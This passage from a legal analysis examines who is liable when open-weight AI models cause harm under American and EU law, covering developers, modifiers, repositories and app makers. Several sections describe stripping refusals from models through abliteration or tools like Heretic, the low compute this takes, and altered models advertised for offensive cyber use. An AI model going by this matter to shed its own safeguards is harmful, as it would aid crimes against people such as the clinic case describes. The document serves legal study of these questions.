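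An open-weight developer would rely on the same arguments. Its argument about prevention would be the weakest, because it could have kept a dangerous model on its own servers or delayed the release. Whether either step would have stopped this particular intruder is a question of causation.

Congress gave gun makers much stronger protection in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The Act blocks most lawsuits against manufacturers and sellers over other people's criminal use of their guns. One exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, if the violation causes the harm. Another allows claims over defective designs, but if someone fired the gun deliberately in committing a crime, the Act treats that crime as the only legal cause of the injury, which is in effect the opposite of the rule in section 449.

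Mexico tried to use the exception for lawbreaking companies. It sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred the suit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted the illegal sales, because knowing that some dealers broke the law and failing to stop them was not enough.

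Developers will probably cite this decision, but it is of limited help against a negligence claim. Aiding and abetting requires a person to take part in a crime and want it to succeed, whereas negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. Mexico had to meet the higher standard because the 2005 Act blocked an ordinary negligence claim. That Act covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, so it does not protect AI developers.

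Without such a statute, a developer would have to persuade a judge that publishing weights deserves the same leniency that New York's court showed gun makers. This is harder to argue because a licensed American gun dealer generally has to run a background check before selling a rifle, while anyone can download many open-weight models.

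## Who is liable under European Union law?

European Union law will soon be much better than American law for the teenager in the malfunction case. Under new rules that apply from 9 December 2026, a company that supplies a defective AI model as part of its business can be liable for the resulting injuries, even if it was careful and charged nothing for the model. The clinic in the misuse case gains almost nothing, because the rules compensate only people, not organisations. The rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A separate law, the AI Act, requires developers to take safety measures but doesn't give victims a right to compensation.

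### From software to compensation

The liability rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to write its rules into national law, which courts then apply. A directive's articles are binding, and courts use the numbered recitals before them to help interpret them.

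Article 4 lists software as a product, ending earlier doubt about whether it was one. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Hosted and local chatbots therefore come under the same rules.

The Directive doesn't mention model weights. A developer could argue that weights are only information, since recital 13 excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". This argument looks weak, because a program runs the weights and the same recital refers to software that causes damage "through its execution". A developer could also argue that it supplied only a model, not a complete AI system. But the weights would then probably be a component of someone else's product, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable.

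The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove carelessness. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The standard is what the public at large may expect, whereas in the American fertiliser case it was limited to the buyer's expectations.

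Two recitals make this test well suited to language models. Under recital 31, warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a developer can't avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. A victim therefore doesn't need to find a faulty line of code or a bad design decision.

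### When and where the rules apply

As first published, the Directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old one covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by extending the new rules to products placed on the market after 8 December.

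Weights released earlier, which would include GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 from the summer of 2026, stay under the 1985 directive. That directive doesn't mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. It also isn't clear when a downloadable file is "placed on the market", which means made available in the Union for the first time. A victim who downloads GLM-5.3 in 2027 could argue that their copy is a new product, just as each car that leaves a factory is a new car. The developer would reply that it released a single file once, in August 2026. The developer's reading seems more natural for an unchanged file, but the text doesn't settle the question.

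The new rules can also cover old weights when they are part of a newer product, such as a companion app released in 2027 that contains a model from 2025.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws, and many will miss the deadline. The most complete survey, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), describes where member states stood about four months before the deadline. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) gives later dates for Germany and Austria, and Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament, covers Sweden.

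| Member state | Latest known progress |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted its law in December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Adopted its law in June 2026 |
| Croatia | Completed its law in July 2026 |
| Germany | Passed its law on 8 October 2026 and published it on 27 October |
| Sweden | A parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| Austria | Had only a ministry's draft on 4 December |
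| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | Had drafts in August |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | Had taken first steps by August but published no draft |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | Had made no known public progress by August |

Some of the countries in the last three rows may have finished since. Where a state is late, a victim generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company. But the court must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

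States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the Directive allows it. The main permitted difference is whether they keep the development-risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine states, including Germany and the Netherlands, have kept this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence should rarely help the developer of a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because the danger is now well known and a developer can test for it.

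Other national differences may go further than the Directive permits. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed an easier test for victims who struggle to prove a technically complex case. Denmark plans to keep its own rule that a distributor must prove it wasn't at fault. Compensation for pain and suffering also varies, because the Directive leaves it to national law.

### When is a free release exempt?

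Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Recital 14 describes such software as openly sharing its source code, which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Because most open-weight releases leave out the training data, a victim could argue that the developer hasn't shared the real source. A court might well accept the weights and the code needed to run them as enough, since people can modify and share a model without the training data. It is usually harder to decide whether the release was commercial.

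A company that publishes weights free of charge and sells hosted access to the same model, as DeepSeek does, could argue that the free download isn't commercial supply. Recital 14 gives two examples of commercial supply, charging a price and collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software, and the download involves neither. Under the same recital, putting software on an open repository doesn't in itself place it on the market.

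The victim has the better argument, which is that a company supplies free weights commercially if they attract customers to a paid service. Under Article 4, supply in the course of a commercial activity counts "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and recital 26 includes products supplied as part of a sponsoring campaign, which has a similar business purpose. Januschewsky, who has an interest in the question because of an app release planned for the near future, has the impression from specialist articles that the business context matters more than the lack of a charge. No court has yet applied the European test to weights. American law probably also treats such a release as commercial.

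Some licences restrict how a model can be used, for example by allowing only research or by requiring very large companies to ask for permission. These licences don't give everyone the freedom that recital 14 describes, so the model probably isn't free and open-source software. Even a ban on building weapons restricts use, so a developer could lose the exemption by adding a sensible safety rule.

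However, a developer that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable. Under Article 11, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, and only commercial supply counts as doing so. A university that publishes weights for research under a restrictive licence could therefore avoid liability. In practice, a developer is safest if it has no business purpose, whatever licence it uses.

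A non-profit organisation is better protected from liability, because recital 14 treats its supply of free software as non-commercial in principle. It can lose that protection if it charges for the model or supplies it as part of a business. A foundation that a company sets up to publish the models behind its paid products would be a difficult case.

If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in that software and the original developer is not. Suppose a university publishes a chatbot model and an app maker sells a companion app based on it. The university never placed anything on the market, while the app maker chose the model, could test it and earns money from the app. This rule lets the victim sue the app maker without discouraging the university from sharing its work. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung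 des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), contains the same rule in section 4.

Victims have no claim under the Directive when nobody in the supply chain is commercial. For example, a teenager harmed while running a charity's model in a hobbyist's free program can't claim against the charity or the hobbyist. Article 8 allows states to set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to sue, but doesn't require them to.

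### Does the developer still control a downloaded model?

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Under Article 11, it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was still within its control. Article 4 defines control partly as the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else.

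That clearly covers a hosted chatbot and an app that updates itself. For downloaded weights, the answer depends on what "supply" means. If publishing a corrected version is enough, the developer keeps control for as long as the developer exists. If the developer must be able to change existing copies, its control ends when the weights are downloaded.

Under Recital 51, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if the owner was offered one and didn't install it. The Directive also doesn't impose a duty to publish updates. A developer that releases and publicises a correction should therefore be safe from claims that it failed to update old copies, while one that knows about a danger and does nothing is more likely to be held liable.

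In the malfunction case, whether the developer is still in control makes little difference to whether the chatbot was defective, because the dangerous behaviour was there from the start. It could matter for the development-risk defence. If the developer is still in control, the court also considers what scientists learned after the release, so the developer can't rely on what they didn't know two years earlier.

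A developer that promises regular updates stays responsible for longer than one that publishes its weights and provides no further support. This gives developers a reason not to promise updates, although users are better off when they do.

A manufacturer also keeps control if it "authorises or consents to" someone else's modification. An open licence gives everyone permission to alter the weights. Read literally, this would leave a commercial developer in control of every altered copy, including one whose refusals a stranger has removed. A court would probably resist making a company liable for changes by people it has never heard of. Recital 18 offers some support for a narrower reading, because it says a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But granting permission in a licence goes further than failing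 to prohibit something, so the developer still faces a risk of liability. It could reduce that risk by forbidding the removal of safeguards. That restriction could forfeit the open-source exemption, but a commercial developer probably doesn't qualify for it anyway.

### When does a modifier become the manufacturer?

Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't already set a standard, a modification is substantial under Article 4 if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

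Removing a model's refusals increases the risk, but it may not meet the condition about foresight. If the developer tested for this change before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a modifier could argue that the developer foresaw it, so it wasn't substantial. It would be perverse if the developer's caution protected the person who made the model more dangerous. A court could avoid that result by treating the modifier as a manufacturer in their own right, because Article 4 also covers anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it.

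Under section 5 of the German government's bill, someone who modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they act without the original manufacturer's consent. A person who modifies a model in Germany might therefore argue that its open licence proves consent.

Making minor changes to a model doesn't make someone its manufacturer. Someone who compresses a model to fit on a gaming graphics card doesn't change its purpose, and would probably become a manufacturer only if the compression made it noticeably more dangerous. A company that retrains a general chatbot to give medical advice has changed its purpose and its risks. Even then, the company isn't liable if it proves that the defect is in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This is hard to prove for a neural network, because fine-tuning can change behaviour that the modifier didn't intend to change.

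### Evidence, disclaimers and limits

The Directive makes complicated cases easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

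Article 10 contains several other presumptions, all of which the defendant can try to rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | It was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage | It was defective |
| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
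| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these could be the most useful against AI developers. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult.

Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so an open-weight developer may have to hand over test results and internal warnings, but not conversations. The claimant may have to disclose evidence as well, so the developer could ask for the teenager's chat history.

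Article 15 prevents manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, so the usual open-licence clause disclaiming all liability has no effect on a claim under the Directive. Recital 56 also rules out caps on damages in national law. Where several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them.

Only individuals, not companies or institutions, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own, although the victim of a breach may have a claim under data protection law. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, but copies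 of a model's weights may last much longer.

### The two cases

In the malfunction case, the teenager has a good claim if the developer released the weights commercially after 8 December 2026. The public can reasonably expect a chatbot not to encourage self-harm. Recital 31 includes children's foreseeable behaviour in a product's foreseeable use, so the developer can't simply reply that it intended the model for adults. The teenager could also ask the court to presume a defect because encouraging self-harm is an obvious malfunction.

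Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a teenager who developed severe depression could claim compensation without having been physically hurt. That claim would be far weaker under American negligence law.

The maker of the free program that loads the model might also be liable if it supplies the program commercially. In Recital 50's example, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from another company. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the app. A program that advertises a ready-made companion and then downloads a particular model would be similar. If the program just lets users load any model they like, its maker probably isn't responsible for the model.

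Compensation is less certain if the developer is outside the Union. The victim can then also sue an importer or the developer's authorised representative in the Union. But if someone downloads the weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer or representative to sue.

In the misuse case, the clinic can't claim because it is an organisation. Its patient can, because a worsening illness is a personal injury, but would probably lose against the developer. A product's foreseeable use includes only misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a worker losing concentration (Recital 31), whereas the intruder used the model to commit a crime. The developer could also argue that its model still refused such requests when it was released, and that the defect arose when the modifier removed the refusals.

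The person who modified the model is in principle a better defendant, but someone who posts an altered model as a hobby hasn't placed it on the market. The patient is then left with a claim in negligence, or its national equivalent, against the person most clearly at fault.

If a court did find the original model defective, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the intruder. Under Article 13, another person's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, which is much stricter than the American rules on superseding causes. Recital 55 applies this rule to attackers who exploit a security flaw in a product. If a flaw in the clinic's commercial software let the intruder in, the patient may therefore find it easier to sue the maker of that software than the maker of the model.

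### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets safety and transparency duties that regulators enforce. It applies directly to companies, without the need for national laws. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025. Public enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

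Articles 53 and 55 relax some requirements for open-source developers, but not for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications).

| Developer's duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
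| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | Yes |

To qualify for the AI Act's exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Under recital 103, a developer that charges for the model or makes money from related services shouldn't benefit. A company that sells hosting for its own open-weight model may therefore lose this exemption as well as the Directive's.

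The AI Act also doesn't require an exempt foreign developer to appoint a representative in the Union. This saves a small research group some trouble, but it may remove the only local party a victim could have sued.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually doesn't take on a provider's duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier who exceeds the limit is responsible only for the modification.

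Removing safeguards takes less computing power than either limit. Even at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of a common data-centre chip, the 2,200 hours that Anthropic needed for GLM-5.3 come to about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which is a quarter of the lower limit and about 400 times less than the higher one. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, though the threshold may be a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork.

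The AI Act's duties can still help a victim in court, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption under the Directive that the product is defective. It is uncertain whether this works for general-purpose models, since some of their duties, such as publishing a training summary, have nothing to do with preventing self-harm. The duty to reduce systemic risks is closer to a safety rule, but it probably applies to few models that fit on a home computer.

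The Union has postponed the rules that would create this presumption most clearly. They cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants, and include duties on risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products now start in August 2028.

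The delay doesn't directly affect either running case, because neither a companion chatbot nor a hacking tool is clearly on the high-risk list. It matters more to someone harmed by a company's local model at work or in a medical setting. Until the duties apply, that person can't rely on the company's failure to keep logs. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system began on schedule in August 2026 and applies to open-source systems too, though the teenager presumably already knew the chatbot was an AI.

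### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The Commission made the proposal in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify European law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The proposal concerned claims based on fault under national law, which both companies and individuals can bring. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, a court could also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI system did. The clinic could have used that presumption against a careless developer or modifier, even one with no commercial purpose.

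The proposal would have helped the clinic modestly, so its withdrawal left a gap in the law. But the clinic would still have had to prove carelessness, which is the hardest part of a claim against a developer whose model someone else altered and misused. National law would also still have decided whether the clinic could recover its lost income.

In a debate in October 2026, Stanciuc reports, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, and the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba described the withdrawal of the earlier proposal as "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the clinic and its patient would receive nothing from a fine under the AI Act, which goes to public funds.

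## What are modifiers, model repositories and app makers responsible for?

Several parties may handle a model between the developer and the user, and American law treats them very differently. A modifier who removes a model's refusals has the weakest excuse, but may be anonymous or too poor to pay damages. Repositories are easy to find and can delete dangerous files, but a 1996 statute probably protects them from most lawsuits. Makers of programs that run any model face little legal risk unless they promote harmful uses or are careless themselves. A company that builds a model into a commercial app is often the best party for a victim to sue, because it can be liable for the model's defects as well as its own mistakes.

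### Modifiers

Suppose a software firm retrains an open-weight model to suggest drug doses at a clinic. The firm knows who will use the model and for what, and it can test the model on realistic cases beforehand. If it skips the tests and a dose the model suggests injures a patient, the patient has a fairly ordinary negligence claim. Product liability is less certain, because the Third Restatement treats custom software as a service.

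The modifier in the misuse case knows which protection the altered model lacks, though not who will download it. They could have kept the model private or shared it only with people they had checked. They would also struggle to argue that the break-in was a superseding cause, since removing a model's refusals creates an obvious risk that it will help with crime.

The best defence of modified models is that they have legitimate uses. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that removes refusals, as saying that removal "turns a model into an answering machine". A security tester has a good reason to want such a model if an unmodified one refuses to attack a client's network even though the client has given permission.

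A jury might accept that defence for a general-purpose release, but it would probably be less willing to accept it for a version of GLM-5.3 that someone using the name Audnai published as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes refusals by disabling the small part of a model that triggers them. Even that label is ambiguous, because security firms also call authorised attacks "offensive".

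A careless modifier can also argue that altering the model made no difference. In July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. If the intruder would otherwise have used another of these models to do the same damage, the clinic may be unable to show that this modifier caused its loss. This result is troubling because every modifier could make the same argument.

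### When the alteration becomes the legal cause

Courts have decided similar disputes about machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine crushed a young worker's hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that manufacturers don't have to design safety features that nobody can get around, even if the alteration was foreseeable. The ruling covered negligence as well as strict liability.

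The same court softened this position in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard. The court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. Many other states go further and allow claims over alterations that the manufacturer should have foreseen.

A developer sued in New York would rely heavily on *Robinson*, because trained refusals are a lot like a safety gate. Peter Henderson wrote in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that a model's creator could also argue that someone who fine-tuned it past its safeguards broke the causal link to the harm. The clinic would reply that its complaint is about the decision to publish a model with dangerous abilities, not the design of its refusals. The clinic has the better argument in a state where courts emphasize foreseeability,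 but it may well lose in New York.

The effect of a change is easier to test in a model than in a moulding machine, because the original model usually still exists. An expert can give the original and the altered version the same inputs many times and compare the results. If only the retrained model's answers include dangerous doses, the retraining is the likely cause, and the developer has a good defence. If both versions make the same mistake equally often, the developer can't blame the firm's retraining, though the firm may still have been careless in choosing that model without testing it.

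For the break-in, the comparison might show that the alteration mattered less than it seems, especially with a model like GLM-5.2, which would help develop attacks even with its safeguards. The developer and the modifier can also both be legal causes of one injury, and juries in most US states can divide the blame between them. Under European law, responsibility depends instead on whether the modification was substantial.

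### Repositories

Repository operators know much less about how a model is used than a company that hosts a chatbot, but they can search models' names, descriptions and tags for suspicious files. *Responsibility follows control* would make distributors responsible for telling people where a model came from and making sure nobody has tampered with it. That would help a company that wants a safe model, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from getting a dangerous model that is accurately labelled.

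Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the main obstacle to suing a repository in the United States. Under this 1996 law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. AOL, for example, escaped liability for users' defamatory posts in 1997 (Fortune, 2025). Courts have also applied the law to decisions about what to take down, so a repository that deletes one dangerous model doesn't become liable for leaving another up.

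The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that the protection has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking. It also doesn't cover anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating the information, so the modifier who altered the weights can't use it.

It isn't settled whether model weights are "information" in this sense. They are data that someone uploaded, but *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out that an AI system can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. People don't ordinarily describe supplying a tool as publishing. A court would probably still protect the repository in the misuse case, because the clinic would be complaining that Hugging Face failed to remove a stranger's file, and courts have rejected very similar complaints under Section 230 for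 decades.

A victim might do better to argue that the repository is a distributor. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company sold on its website, and that Section 230 did not protect it. However, Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package, so it looked much more like a retailer than a website that lets people download strangers' files for free.

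Hugging Face has a weaker defence when it runs a model as well as hosting it. Its Spaces feature lets people use models through a web browser, usually on computers that Hugging Face provides. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune that Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users say, "not for what the platforms themselves generate". An outsider builds the Space, but Hugging Face supplies the computer that produces the output. The company has a better claim to be only a host when users download a model and run it on their own machines.

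AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that just 3% of the Spaces it audited showed evidence of output moderation. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face about the group's finding that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a woman in a photograph. Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but said that it couldn't filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Even if that is true of Spaces, the company should still remove any downloadable file whose description advertises a banned use.

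### What repositories remove, and why

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It doesn't clearly prohibit a model just because someone has removed its refusals. In early October 2026 it took down Audnai's "offensive cyber" model but left up another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account, which Audnai says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker found other publishers' models marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one.

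Hugging Face's earlier decisions also look inconsistent. It blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president's voice, citing rules against impersonation and the terms of the underlying software, but left up similar models of Joe Biden. In July 2026 it took down some pages promoting "nudifying" services after WIRED contacted it.

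Payment companies have had more visible influence on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. In May 2025 the site lost its credit card processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, it banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors as well as new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

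Users then organised to save the banned models. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Deleting a file from one repository therefore does little to stop a determined community, but it may stop casual users who would otherwise find the file with a quick search. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but that doing so is different from offering the results to everyone.

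### European hosting rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives repositories more conditional protection. A hosting service isn't liable for illegal content it stores if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* explains that hosts must give people a way to report illegal content, and that online platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions. EU users who dislike Hugging Face's response can take the dispute to a certified outside body, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*.

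The clinic could report the altered model, but it would have to explain why the file is illegal. Using a model to break into a network is unlawful, but a model isn't obviously unlawful just because it answers every question. The law is clearer on sexual deepfakes. AI Forensics describes a new European ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual sexual images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The European Commission was examining the findings about Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

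A repository that ignores a valid report loses its protection, and whether it is liable to the victim then depends on national law. The Act gives a right to compensation for breaches of its duties, but only to people who use the service, and the clinic may never have visited the website.

### Programs that run any model

The maker of a program like Ollama or LM Studio supplies a general tool and usually can't see which altered model a user has loaded.

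If a user commits a crime with such a program, the closest precedents come from copyright law, under which someone can be liable for helping another person infringe a copyright. This is called contributory liability. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film companies sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

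In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against two companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses. They had advertised to users of earlier pirate services, declined to filter out infringing files, and relied on heavy use of the software for their revenue. A jury could conclude from this that they wanted people to infringe.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) set a much stricter limit. Over roughly two years, a company working for record labels sent 163,148 infringement notices to Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. The labels said Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

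The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or if its service has no significant lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) says the decision seemingly rejects a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, which could make a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

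By this standard, the maker of an ordinary model-running program would win easily. Its program has many lawful uses, and it doesn't receive notices of misuse like the ones Cox received. A maker that bundled an altered model with its program and advertised the program as a way to break into company networks would be closer to Grokster.

But *Cox* shouldn't decide an injury case. The case concerned when one party is liable for another's wrong, and the majority was reluctant to expand liability that the Copyright Act doesn't mention. Under negligence law, people are liable for their own carelessness, and state courts develop most of the rules. A program maker could therefore be liable for a reckless default setting even if it never wanted anyone to commit a crime. A state judge might still draw on the Court's concern for useful technology when deciding whether the program maker owed a duty.

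Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result in *Cox* but would have kept open other kinds of liability, including aiding and abetting. Her opinion is more useful for injury cases because it draws on general tort law. She wrote that someone who gives another person a gun, knowing for certain that they will shoot someone, could be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot. General awareness that some customers are criminals isn't enough, and Mexico's lawsuit against gun makers failed on that point. An app maker would risk liability if its support staff helped a user who had asked for help with an attack on a named clinic.

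This reasoning doesn't apply to the malfunction case, because nobody else committed a wrong that the program maker could have helped commit. The teenager would have to base a claim against the program maker on negligence or product liability. That claim would be stronger if the program had recommended that chatbot to new users, and much weaker if the teenager had found the chatbot's file elsewhere and loaded it.

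### App makers and the component-parts rule

An app maker controls more than the maker of a general program. It chooses the model and its tools, and it writes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every conversation). *Responsibility follows control* gives the example of an AI agent that proposes deleting an article from a website. The website's software determines whether the agent has permission, whether anyone can undo the deletion, and whether a record remains. If a company lets a model delete medical records with no backup, both that decision and the model's bad suggestion contribute to the harm.

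Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, a commercial supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in work that makes the finished product defective. Otherwise, the supplier isn't liable for what someone else makes with the component. Giving the buyer technical advice doesn't by itself count as substantial participation. Judge Conway applied a very similar rule to Google in *Garcia*.

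A federal appeals court applied this rule in 1996 to jaw implants that a company called Vitek had made partly from Teflon it bought from DuPont. The implants broke down and Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. The court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and DuPont hadn't designed the implants. The Supreme Court's asbestos decision in *DeVries* was tougher on manufacturers that fail to warn about parts added later, but it applies only to maritime cases.

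Suppose that, in a variation on the malfunction case, the teenager used a commercial companion app with an open-weight model inside it. If a court treats both the model and the app as products and both companies acted commercially, the rule would probably work like this:

| What went wrong | Developer of the model | App maker |
|---|---|---|
| The unaltered model encourages self-harm in ordinary conversation | Liable if this makes the model defective | Also liable, as the seller of an app with a defective part |
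| The app's system prompt tells a sound model never to disagree with the user | Not liable | Liable |
| The developer's engineers help design the app around that prompt | Liable if they substantially participated | Liable |
| The app maker puts a sound coding model into a companion app without testing it | Probably not liable | Liable if the app is defective |

It is hard to decide whether a general-purpose model is sound, because a model that is excellent at writing code may be terrible at comforting a lonely teenager. DuPont's Teflon, by contrast, behaves in much the same way in every frying pan. A developer would find it hard to compare itself to DuPont if it recommended its model for companionship, but would have a better chance if it clearly said it built the model for programmers.

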